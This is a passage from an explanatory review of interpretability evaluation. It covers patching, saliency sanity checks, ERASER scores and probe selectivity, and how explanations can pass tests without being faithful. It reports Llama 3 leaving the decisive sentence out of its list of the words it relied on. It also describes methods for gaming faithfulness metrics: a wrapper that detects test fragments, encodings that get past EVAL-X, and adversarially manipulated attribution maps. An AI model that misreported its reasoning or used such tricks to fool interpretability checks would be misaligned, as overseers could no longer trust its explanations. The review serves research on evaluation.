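# How interpretability claims can pass their tests without explaining the model

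## Passing a test without explaining the model

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain which parts of a neural network take part in a behaviour and what those parts compute. Developers don't write these computations by hand. Training produces them by adjusting millions or billions of numerical parameters, and nobody knows quite how the result works. Researchers therefore have no blueprint to check an explanation against, so they use a measurable proxy for its correctness. For example, they might expect that if the explanation is right, switching off the parts it names will disrupt the behaviour, or that someone who has read it will be able to predict when a given part becomes active. The *success criterion* of a claim is the stated test or score by which researchers judge it.

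A *compliant solution* is an explanation or method that meets the success criterion without explaining how the model works. The term does not imply dishonesty, since a compliant solution can arise unintentionally. Whether something is a compliant solution also depends on what people claim about it. A classifier that recovers a sentence's topic from a network's internal numbers shows something real about those numbers, and it becomes a compliant solution only when someone offers it as an account of how the network works. Compliant solutions lack *faithfulness*, the accuracy with which an explanation reflects the computation the model performs. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by 29 researchers, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) wrote that researchers in the field had commonly mistaken hypotheses for conclusions, and that faithful explanations are often hard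 to tell from merely plausible ones.

### Inside a language model

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. At the end it produces a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The numbers it computes at an internal point along the way are its *activations*. In a transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and a block called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the information at each position. Both add their output to a running total, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the total after layer $\ell$ as

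$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k),$$

where $h_0$ is the initial encoding of the text. Because the total is a sum, a researcher can take out or replace one component's contribution and let the rest of the model run on.

Many experiments of this kind use a small grammatical task that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) called indirect object identification, or IOI, in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent model continues with "Mary". Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" makes "John" the correct continuation. The two sentences differ by one word, and each has a single correct next token, so scoring the model's answers takes no judgement.

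Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They scored it by *logit difference*, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. They then proposed a *circuit* for the task, meaning a subset of the model's components and connections that carries it out. Rival circuits were proposed later.

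Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because the model gets some prompts wrong, and reports an accuracy of 79.7%, presumably lower because the correct name has to score higher than every other token, not just the other name. The published answer is also widely known now, so an AI agent that appears to rediscover the circuit may be remembering it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a response in which GPT-5 describes the circuit, cites earlier work and tutorials, and wrongly credits the original paper to Anthropic (Wang and most of the co-authors were at Redwood Research).

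### Reading, ablating and patching

The least invasive way to study activations is to read them. Researchers usually do this by training a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a property of the input, such as which name came first, from the activations alone.

*Ablation* removes a component's contribution to see how the model's behavior changes. Wang and colleagues found that setting the contribution to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on the component's usual average value. They instead replaced each activation with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. That average preserves the sentence's grammar and the fact that a name belongs in a certain place, but removes the information about which name occurs twice.

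*Activation patching* replaces an activation with the value it takes on a different input. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the model. For IOI, the researcher first runs the sentence whose answer is "Mary" and saves the activations. The second run uses the altered sentence, whose answer is "John". The third run repeats the altered sentence, but with one component's activation, say the output of a single attention head, overwritten by the value saved from the first. If the model now leans towards "Mary", that head carries something that tells the two sentences apart. The usual score is the share of the original behaviour that the patch restores:

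$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{altered}}}{LD_{\text{original}} - LD_{\text{altered}}}$$

Here $LD$ is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". If it is 3.5 on the original sentence, −3.5 on the altered one and 0 after the patch, the patch has restored half the behaviour.

Patching has limits that affect every method built on it. It finds only components that respond to the difference between the two inputs, so a head that registers "a name comes next" in both sentences will look irrelevant. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that copying activations from the original run into the altered one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether the behaviour needs them. The results can differ when either of two heads can do a job alone, because restoring one brings the behaviour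 back but corrupting one changes nothing. Wang and colleagues found similar redundancy in GPT-2 small. When they ablated the heads that copy the right name to the output, normally idle backup heads took over part of the work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which such backups made up for about 70% of the lost contribution, which makes an important component look less than a third as important as it is.

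### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary policy, that any statistical pattern tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits Strathern with the later, more familiar generalisation that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Interpretability researchers now apply the law to their own scores. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examines the short labels that people and language models write for units extracted from a model's activations. A label such as "plural nouns" can score well even though it fits many different units, and the rate of such collisions in the paper's corpus was 82.1%. The paper argues that tuning labels to a detection score will keep producing broad phrases, whether or not they identify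 the unit. This is plausible, but the 82.1% figure is weak evidence for it, because experts with ample data and time wrote those labels by hand. The collisions therefore reflect the coarseness of ordinary vocabulary more than the effect of optimisation.

Goodhart's law covers several mechanisms, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four. The paper is about policy and machine learning in general, and the interpretability examples here fit its categories only loosely.

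*Regressional* Goodhart affects any selection based on an imperfect measure. If the measure is the true quality plus random error, $M = G + \text{error}$, then selecting candidates with high $M$ also favors those whose errors happened to raise their scores. When quality and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a candidate's expected quality is only half as far above average as its score. A researcher who grades a hundred candidate descriptions of a neuron on a small sample of text and keeps the highest-scoring one should expect its score to drop on new text.

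In the *extremal* variant, selection reaches a region where the measure and the goal are no longer related as they were before. Researchers often decide what a neuron or direction means by reading the texts that activate it most, but that meaning may not hold across the ordinary range of activations. Sharkey and colleagues cite a case in which people who read the top examples for directions in BERT, a Google language model, settled on very different meanings depending on which data set the examples came from.

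*Causal* Goodhart comes from acting on the measure directly. For example, a model is easier to read when each unit responds to one recognisable thing, so researchers have trained models to have units that look that way. According to Sharkey and colleagues, many of these attempts let superposition "sneak through". Superposition means packing more features into a layer than it has dimensions, and it is one of the main reasons units are hard to read. In those cases, training made the units look easier to read but left some of the superposition in place.

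In the *adversarial* variant, someone manipulates the explanation for their own ends. Attribution maps, for example, are meant to show which parts of an input drove a model's decision. Sharkey and colleagues list work showing that an adversary can train a model, or slightly alter an input, so that the map shows whatever they want.

### How compliant solutions arise

Goodhart's law applies when someone optimizes for a measure, but a result can also pass a test that no one is optimizing for. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in emotional situations, and found spots in its brain that appeared to track the emotions. The standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise on a copy of BERT with random weights, which had learned nothing. The experiment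 took the model's activations on 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, divided them by layer and by principal component (the directions along which the activations vary most), and correlated each piece with whether the sentence was positive. Some pieces passed the conventional threshold of p < 0.05 by chance, as about one comparison in twenty does when there is no real correlation. The paper deliberately omits the standard correction for multiple comparisons and states that the correlations are not expected to survive it.

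Selecting the best score from many attempts makes a lucky pass likely. Twenty independent attempts at a 5% threshold give a 64% chance of at least one pass even when there is no real effect, and a researcher who tested all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small at that threshold should expect about seven false positives. Correcting for the number of tests works only if someone has counted them, and many attempts are never counted. Zhang and Nanda found that two common ways of corrupting the IOI sentence, swapping a name and adding random noise, picked out different heads as important under every metric they tried. A researcher who chooses the method after seeing the results therefore has several chances to pass. Barez and colleagues list the selective reporting of favourable examples, without failures or coverage statistics, among the field's standing problems.

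A training or search procedure that keeps adjusting an explanation until its score is high will use whatever raises the score, including routes its designers overlooked. Barez and colleagues describe an example in methods that learn a mapping between a network's activations and the variables of a hypothesised algorithm. If the mapping is flexible enough, it can match even a randomly initialised network to that algorithm, and the fit is then due to the mapping.

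Finally, a researcher may deliberately build a solution that passes a test without explaining the model, to check whether the test can rule it out. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines a test in which a language model is given an explanation of a unit and a text excerpt with certain tokens marked, and judges whether the marked tokens match the explanation. The paper compares the language model with a rule that doesn't use the explanation and checks only whether the token in the centre of the excerpt is marked. The rule scored higher on the test's items than the language models had.

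The same paper has evidence that explanations graded this way still carried information about their units, even though the test items leaked the answer. On natural text without the positional cue, real explanations let a simulator predict a unit's activity with a correlation of 0.331, averaged over 49 units, compared with 0.013 for explanations shuffled between units. A deliberate construction shows that a test can be passed without explaining the model, so a pass is weaker evidence than it seemed. Determining whether any published finding passed this way requires re-examining that finding.

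Sharkey and colleagues note Freiesleben and König's view that adversarial examples do not truly undermine attribution maps, because they are so unlike the problems interpretability faces in practice. This is a fair point about how often a map misleads an honest user, but it is much weaker when the map is supposed to detect that a model or developer is hiding something.

### Present, used, or helpful for prediction

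Many disputes over compliant solutions arise because somebody claimed more than the test measured. A probe measures whether information is present in the activations, and information can be present without the model using it. For example, a probe on GPT-2 small might well recover, at the last word of the IOI sentence, that the scene is a store, though the choice between Mary and John does not depend on it. Barez and colleagues point out that activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later part of the model uses. A simple probe on the activations of the randomised BERT predicted sentiment with an accuracy that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls nontrivial. This need not be luck, because random weights scramble the words of a review without erasing them, and the probe can learn from what remains. The error is to report the probe's success as something the network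 worked out.

Ablation and patching test whether the model *uses* the information by changing it and measuring the effect on the output. These tests give stronger evidence about the computation, but they can mislead in both directions. If the output doesn't change, the reason may only be that a backup component took over. A change in the output may occur because the intervention put the model into a state it never normally enters, as Zhang and Nanda suspect happens with random noise. Under noise, one attention head that helps with IOI appeared to hurt performance.

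The remaining test is whether a *person* can predict the model better after reading the explanation. Barez and colleagues call this gain explanation utility and define it as the probability of a correct prediction with the explanation minus the probability without it. This comes close to what Sharkey and colleagues mean by understanding, which is the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. But a person can also predict the model well without knowing its mechanism. The rule "it prefers the name that has appeared once" is enough to predict the choice between the two names correctly in 99.3% of Wang and colleagues' sentences. And since most English speakers would guess "Mary" with no help, even a perfect account of the circuit would have almost no utility on those sentences. It could have some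 only on inputs where the model does something a reader would not expect.

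## Highlighted inputs, 2018 to 2023

Saliency methods produce attribution maps, which highlight the pixels of a photograph, say, or the words of a film review. The simplest method uses the gradient. If $S(x)$ is a network's score for the class "bird" and $x$ is the image, the map is

$$E(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x},$$

which gives, for each pixel, how much the score would rise or fall if that pixel changed slightly. These maps tend to look speckled, and researchers devised variants that look cleaner. Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient backwards through the network as usual but sets negative values to zero along the way. GradCAM highlights coarse regions, using a late layer in which each value still corresponds to a patch of the image, and Guided GradCAM multiplies the two maps together. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real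 one, then multiplies the total by the difference between the two images.

For some time, people judged a heatmap mainly by whether it looked sensible. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) describe a heatmap that highlights a cat's ears and a viewer who concludes that the network recognises cats by their ears. They argue that such a heatmap gives viewers a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it is faithful to the model. In one user study they cite, on a model that answers questions about images, seeing the heatmaps did not help people predict what the model would do. In another, the heatmaps helped only weakly.

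### Maps from a network with random weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a way to test saliency maps without relying on visual judgement. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is removed. They took Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, and replaced its weights with random ones block by block, from the output back to the input, recomputing the maps as they went. In a second test, they trained smaller networks on pictures of digits and clothing with shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise its training labels but does no better than guessing on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels. Researchers later applied the same kind of random control to sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite activations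 as sums of a few learned directions.

Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the weight-randomization test. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps barely changed even when every weight was random. For Integrated Gradients, the result depended on the measure. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks were randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute importance stayed similar, but the pattern of positive and negative values was lost almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Adebayo and colleagues attributed the outline to the multiplication by the image, since even a random gradient multiplied by a picture of a bird looks like a bird. They also ran an ordinary edge detector, which uses no network, and its output looked strikingly like some of the maps.

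So a map could satisfy a viewer while carrying almost no information about the network. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images had skewed the result. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a trained network and a random one might both correctly produce a map of the digit. They instead paired ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, so that only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation then highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both photographs for a random one. This is good evidence that the method responds to the weights in at least some settings, but it consists mostly of example maps judged by eye, which was the original problem.

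Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that a method can get an excellent score on the randomisation test by outputting noise. A method scores well when its maps before and after randomisation have little in common, and two maps of pure noise have almost nothing in common. Plain gradient maps, which are noisy, may owe part of their success to this. Failure is also hard to interpret. In ResNet-34, a network with connections that let signals skip layers, randomising one layer left the class scores significantly correlated with the original ones, so even a faithful map should change little. Guided Backpropagation also beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients when they blurred image patches in order of their marked importance and measured how fast the model's confidence fell. A map that stays the same after complete randomisation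 is still suspect, but the test is a poor way to rank methods that pass it.

### Deleting the highlighted words

Researchers who work on text had adopted a test much like Binder and colleagues' blurring. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. Agreement with those passages shows that an explanation is plausible to a reader, but not that the model relied on the same words. For faithfulness they proposed two scores based on the model's own confidence. Let $x$ be the full text, $e$ the highlighted words, $x \setminus e$ the text with those words deleted, and $f$ the model's confidence in the label it predicted for the full text. Then

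$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus e),$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = f(e) - f(x).$$

Sufficiency here follows the sign convention in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023), so higher is better for both scores. DeYoung and colleagues subtracted in the opposite order. They also reported scores for randomly highlighted words for comparison, and wrote that they did not claim their metrics were necessarily the best.

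Hsia and colleagues illustrate comprehensiveness with a two-sentence film review: "I like this movie. The acting is great." The model is 0.7 confident that the review is positive. Deleting the highlighted words lowers its confidence to 0.4, so comprehensiveness is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. If the model instead gave the remaining words a confidence of 0.0, the score would be 0.7, the highest possible for this review, even though the model would treat the full review exactly as before.

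This test is weak because the words left after deleting the highlighted ones are not a film review. A model trained only on whole reviews has not been trained to handle fragments, so if its confidence drops, the cause may be the missing evidence or the strangeness of the text. Hooker and colleagues had raised this problem for images in 2019 and proposed ROAR, in which the researcher deletes the highlighted parts throughout the dataset and retrains the model on what is left. Hsia and colleagues point out that the retrained model is no longer the one that needed explaining. Tests of circuits have a related problem with altered inputs.

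### A wrapper that recognises the test

Hsia and colleagues turned this weakness into a method for raising the scores. They collected three versions of every training text: the original, the highlighted words alone, and the text without those words. They then trained a second model, the case detector, to classify which version it had received and, for the two partial versions, which label the explanation belonged to. With two labels, that makes five cases. Finally, they wrapped the detector around the original classifier. If the detector classifies an input as a whole text, the wrapper returns the original classifier's output. If it detects highlighted words for the label "positive", the wrapper returns a confidence of 1 for "positive". If it detects a text with those words removed, the wrapper returns a confidence of 0 for "positive".

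If the full-text confidence is $c$, sufficiency can reach at most $1 - c$ and comprehensiveness at most $c$, so the two together cannot exceed 1. On the Movies dataset of film reviews, Hsia and colleagues obtained these scores:

| Source of the highlights | Comprehensiveness, unwrapped | Comprehensiveness, wrapped | Sum of both scores, unwrapped | Sum of both scores, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
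| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.05 | 0.77 |

LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on many altered copies of the text. The classifier's F1 score, a measure of how well it predicts the labels, was 92.4 in every row, with and without the wrapper. Random words scored higher with the wrapper than any real method did without it, even though choosing words at random doesn't use the model. Most of the gain was in comprehensiveness. Sufficiency rose by only 0.05 on average because the unwrapped classifier was already 85.8% confident when given only the highlighted words.

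The wrapper lowered F1 by as much as 1.5 points on two other datasets, presumably because the detector mistook some whole texts for fragments. This loss is small compared with the improvement in scores.

The inflated scores measure a real effect: the wrapped model's confidence collapses when someone deletes the highlighted words. But it is a mistake to infer from this how the model reads a whole review, because the wrapper uses separate mechanisms for whole reviews and for reviews with words deleted.

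### Explanations that encode the answer

One way to avoid the problem of fragments is to build a model in which a selector highlights part of the input and a predictor, which only ever sees that part, classifies the input. DeYoung and colleagues regarded such models as inherently faithful, because the researcher knows exactly which snippets the predictor used.

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) showed how this can go wrong when the selector and predictor are trained together. They applied a method called L2X to handwritten digits and let the selector pass only one pixel to the predictor, which still classified 96.0% of the digits correctly. Since one pixel's brightness is not enough to identify a digit, the selector encodes the answer in the pixel's position. It has access to the whole image, so it can classify the digit itself and select one position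 for a 3 and another for a 7, and the predictor learns to map each position to a digit. The 784 pixels provide more than enough positions for ten digits. Hsia and colleagues give an equivalent example for text, in which the selector highlights a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one.

Jethani and colleagues designed EVAL-X to catch this. They train a separate evaluator model on images in which each pixel is hidden at random with probability one half. Because the hiding doesn't depend on the image, the positions of the visible pixels reveal nothing about the label, and the evaluator can learn only from their values. The researcher then gives the evaluator the explanations to classify. On this test, L2X's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 11.4%, about the level of guessing. Jethani and colleagues' own method, REAL-X, also trains its predictor on random masks, and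 its accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 86.7%. Training on random masks also means that partial images are no longer unfamiliar inputs for the evaluator. However, because the evaluator is a different model from the one under study, EVAL-X can show that the highlighted parts support the label but not that the original model relied on them.

Hsia and colleagues got two encodings past the evaluator on the Movies dataset, counting an explanation as caught if accuracy under the evaluator was more than ten points below the model's. The first encoding highlights the words in the review that are most typical, in the training data, of the model's predicted label. Highlights of one and five words were caught, with evaluator accuracies of 61.5% and 77.6% against the model's 92.5%. Ten words passed with 83.7%, and a hundred words reached 92.4%. The second encoding highlights any single word that makes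 the evaluator give the predicted label. With access to the evaluator's weights, this matches the model's accuracy exactly. Without access, Hsia and colleagues trained four imitations of the evaluator and let them vote, which was enough to pass with highlights of 50 words or more. Neither encoding uses any information about how the model works beyond its predicted label.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, gave a partial defence of EVAL-X, along with the first general definition of what it was meant to catch. Let $x_v$ be the values of the highlighted parts, $E_v$ the fact that the method chose those parts, and $y$ the label. An explanation encodes when

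$$y \not\perp E_v \mid x_v = a$$

for some explanations it actually gives. In words, knowing that the method picked these parts tells you something about the label that the parts themselves do not. Puli and colleagues proved that no encoding explanation can achieve the best possible EVAL-X score. ROAR fails even this requirement. The proof does not contradict Hsia and colleagues, whose encodings needed only to come within ten points on a trained evaluator. It also offers little protection in practice, because people want short explanations, and short explanations often cannot reach the best possible score.

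Puli and colleagues showed that EVAL-X can favour an explanation that hides part of what determines the label. They used images made of four patches, in which a colour determines which of two animal photographs sets the label. One explanation showed the photograph that set the label but hid the colour. It scored −0.41 on EVAL-X, better than the −0.61 of an explanation that always showed the same photograph and encoded nothing. Their replacement, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for the extra information conveyed by the choice of which parts to show. This reversed the order, with the first explanation scoring −0.87 and the second −0.61. Estimating the penalty requires training further models, whose errors can distort it.

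### Would anyone build such a wrapper?

The experiment by Hsia and colleagues does not show that any published ERASER score was inflated, and probably no honest researcher would attach a fragment detector to a model. DeYoung and colleagues compared several kinds of highlighting on one ordinary model, with no detector to raise any of their scores. On film reviews, LIME's comprehensiveness was 0.187 and that of random words was 0.058, a difference that is probably meaningful. Comparisons between different models are less reliable, because part of each score then depends on how each model treats fragments.

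The reply is much weaker against encoding, because encoding has appeared without anyone intending it. L2X used pixel positions as a code, although nobody designed it to. REAL-X was designed to prevent encoding, yet when Puli and colleagues limited it to one patch of their four-patch images, it left out the colour on every image in the dataset. They also asked Meta's language model Llama 3 to judge reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow" and to list all the words it had relied on. Some reviews ended with an instruction to reverse the adjectives. On more than 70% of the data, Llama 3 listed the adjective that applied to the film but left out the closing sentence, which determined which adjective applied.

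Hsia and colleagues answer the objection by arguing that people publish a benchmark so that others will try to raise the score, and that it works only if sustained effort to do so brings the intended progress. Lowering the error rate on ImageNet, for example, took real advances in computer vision. On this view, optimising a metric within its rules should not "be regarded as mere 'gaming'", and a metric on which a wrapper can get a near-maximum score is unsuitable as a benchmark even if everybody behaves well. This seems right for leaderboards and for any method trained directly on the score. A researcher could still use comprehensiveness as a rough diagnostic on a model that nobody has optimised for it.

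### Saliency evaluation in 2025 and 2026

Both families of test are still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces an image classifier with built-in saliency maps and reports Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test as evidence for them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy with a checklist for reporting results, lists comprehensiveness and sufficiency among several non-equivalent measures of faithfulness. Another listed measure checks whether the importance scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and on a baseline. Some methods guarantee this sum by construction and so, according to the taxonomy, pass trivially.

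Masked inputs also remain a problem, because a researcher who removes pixels has to replace them with something, such as black or a blur. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites an earlier comparison in which the ranking of six saliency methods changed with this choice, and tries to explain why metrics that rely on masking are currently unreliable. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) examines the model's internal features as well as its output. It checks whether the prediction on a masked image still depends on the features that produced it on the original, and whether an entirely black image can generate evidence for the predicted class.

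A different remedy is to change the model's training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful only if its scores predict what happens when someone intervenes on the input, and if the model trained on inputs altered in that way. For masking, the model must have seen masked text during training. This second condition addresses the problem that fragments are unfamiliar to the model, but what the model learned to do with them also matters. Hsia and colleagues trained their wrapper's detector on exactly the fragments that the test uses, so the condition would not by itself exclude the wrapper.

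Researchers can also intervene on the model's activations instead of masking inputs. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) steers each of 116 latents, which are individual entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, and compares the effects with scores from SHAP, a method that divides the credit for a prediction among its inputs. For a linear probe, SHAP's scores had a correlation of 0.256 with how much a latent mattered and −0.054, indistinguishable from zero, with which way it pushed the output. The probe's own weights correlated better with direction, at 0.410. The agreement on importance was higher when the steering applied only to the last token, the position that SHAP had scored, than when it applied to every token.

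## Probes that learn the task themselves, 2019 to 2026

Researchers used probes to find out what a model computed from its input, because a heatmap shows only which parts of the input the model may have relied on. In their survey, Barez and colleagues place the height of this work between 2016 and 2019, when probing studies catalogued many properties present in activations, from syntactic categories to sentence length.

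A common example is part-of-speech tagging, in which the task is to label each word of a sentence as a noun, a verb, an adjective and so on. The researcher runs annotated sentences through a trained model, keeps the model's weights fixed, and saves the activation $h$ at each word. The probe then learns to predict the human label from $h$ alone. A linear probe computes

$$\text{softmax}(Ah + b),$$

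where training sets $A$ and $b$, and the softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. A multilayer probe inserts one or more layers of hidden units, which let it learn more complicated rules. The success criterion is accuracy on sentences that the probe has not seen.

High accuracy looked like good evidence that the model had encoded what the probe was testing for. A probe receives one word's activation and not the sentence, so if it can label "love" as a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in "they love it", the model must have put some information about the context into that activation. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) quote an earlier comparison of probes with thermometers placed at many points in a network, but they prefer to compare a probe with a craftsperson, whose results depend on skill as well as on materials. By 2021 there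 were enough objections of this kind that *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviewed the method's shortcomings alongside its successes.

Most words nearly always have the same part of speech. "The", for example, is always a determiner. A probe that can identify a word from its activation can therefore learn a table from words to tags, and its accuracy then shows only that the activation identifies the word, which was already known. Such a table can tag most words correctly. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020), a probe tagged 93.7% of words correctly using only the input layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, where each word's vector doesn't depend on the rest of the sentence.

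### A random label for every word

Hewitt and Liang designed a test of how well a probe can memorise such a table. They draw a random label for each word type, meaning each distinct word in the vocabulary, and give that label to every occurrence of the word. "Cat" might become a verb and "the" an adjective, in every sentence. These labels follow no grammatical rule, so the probe can predict them only by recognising the word and remembering its label. Hewitt and Liang call this a *control task*, and define

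$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

Suppose a test set has 1,000 words, 950 of which also occurred in the training sentences. A probe that memorised the label of every training word would get those 950 right on the control task, plus a few of the others by chance. Probe A gets 960 words right with the real labels and 930 with the random ones, so its selectivity is 96 − 93 = 3 points. Probe B gets 950 and 600 right, so its selectivity is 95 − 60 = 35 points. Probe A is slightly more accurate, but it could have reached nearly all of that accuracy by memorising a label for each word. Probe B is much worse at memorising labels, so its 95% is better evidence that the activations group words by part of speech.

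Hewitt and Liang trained probes on the first layer of ELMo that takes context into account, using newspaper text with 45 tags:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

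The multilayer probes were 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one but more than 20 points less selective. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely reduced accuracy, so probes of the usual size had far more capacity than the task required. The most popular way to restrain a probe was dropout, which switches off random units during training. It did not help, and the selectivity of the one-layer probe fell slightly, to 4.1.

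These results show that a large probe can memorise, but they do not show that it did so on the real task. Hewitt and Liang's evidence that it did is suggestive at best. They found that the multilayer probe often tagged "Systems", in company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", as a plural proper noun. They suspected that the probe had formed this category itself by combining separate cues for "plural" and "proper noun".

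Selectivity also changed how ELMo's layers compared. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the first contextual layer, 96.6% on the second, and 96.3% on an untrained network that received the same word vectors. The second layer was barely more accurate than the untrained network, but its selectivity was 31.4, against 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang attribute this to word identity being harder to recover from the second layer, so a probe there has to rely on other information.

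### Flexible and simple probes

Restricting the probe lowers its accuracy on tasks that depend more on context. One such task is to find the word that each word grammatically depends on. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3%, and a bilinear probe, the nearest equivalent of a linear probe for pairs of words, scored 89.0%. Their selectivities were −0.7 and 6.6, respectively. The larger probe's additional 3.3 points could come from syntax that ELMo stores in a form the bilinear probe cannot read, or from a rule that the larger probe learned during its own training.

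Success with a simple probe is stronger evidence than success with a flexible one, because it shows that the information is in a form that later parts of the model could easily pick up. But a simple probe may miss information that is there in a complicated form, so failure is more informative when the probe is flexible. One sensible response is to run both. *Refit the Probe* (2026) repeated an analysis with a nonlinear probe and got 0.969 where the linear one had got 0.961 in one transformer layer, so the restriction to linear probes had hidden very little there. The same trade-off affects sparse probing, which limits a probe to a few latents of a sparse autoencoder, and causal tests that fit a flexible map between activations and hypothesised variables.

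Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the preference for simple probes. They took the purpose of probing to be measuring how much information an activation $R$ carries about a tag $T$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R),$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the tag, in bits, and $H(T \mid R)$ is what remains once the activation is known. A probe's average prediction error, measured in bits, can never be lower than $H(T \mid R)$. Every probe therefore gives a lower limit on the information, and the best probe gives the closest estimate, however complex it is. On this view, asking whether the activations encode the structure or the probe learned the task is "a false dichotomy".

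Their argument rests on the data-processing inequality, a theorem stating that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. A probe's predictions therefore cannot contain more information about a word's tag than the language model's activations do, and the activations cannot contain more than the sentence does. If no two sentences produce exactly the same activations, which is almost certain, the activations contain exactly as much information about the tags as the sentence. A perfect probe would then give the same result for BERT as for the raw text, so researchers would learn about English but nothing about BERT. The model can only make the information easier to extract.

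Pimentel and colleagues said that this conclusion is a reason not to use the best probe as evidence about a model, and they urged researchers to study how easily information can be extracted instead. The conclusion also clarifies the original worry about probes that "learn the task". Such a probe adds no information about the word it labels, but its weights supply the rule that turns that information into a label. It remains unclear how much of that rule the model had already learned.

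Pimentel and colleagues compared a multilingual version of BERT with fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context, in eleven languages. On part-of-speech tagging, BERT's activations yielded more information in only five of them, and the gain was always below 9% of the total uncertainty. On labelling grammatical relations, the largest gain was about 12%, in English. For some languages the estimated gain on tagging was negative. In theory the true gain can't be negative, because BERT's activations also identify the word, so the probes had failed to extract information that was there. This suggests that ease of extraction matters in practice.

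Pimentel and colleagues also objected to control tasks. The best method on a control task is a lookup table, so maximising selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising. Yet people learn much of their language, including its vocabulary, by memorising it. This is a fair objection to choosing probes by selectivity alone, but a table memorised by a probe still isn't evidence about the model.

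### What selectivity leaves mixed together

Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe itself could learn a control task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a result that doesn't fit this. They did away with the separate classifier. Instead, they appended the word in question to the sentence and had GPT-2 output a symbol for its tag as the next token. To instruct the model, they trained 200 "virtual tokens", which are learned vectors placed before the text, and left GPT-2's own weights alone. They compared this prompt with ordinary probes, on GPT-2 small and on a copy with random weights:

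| Method | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity | Real tags, random weights (%) | Random tags, random weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
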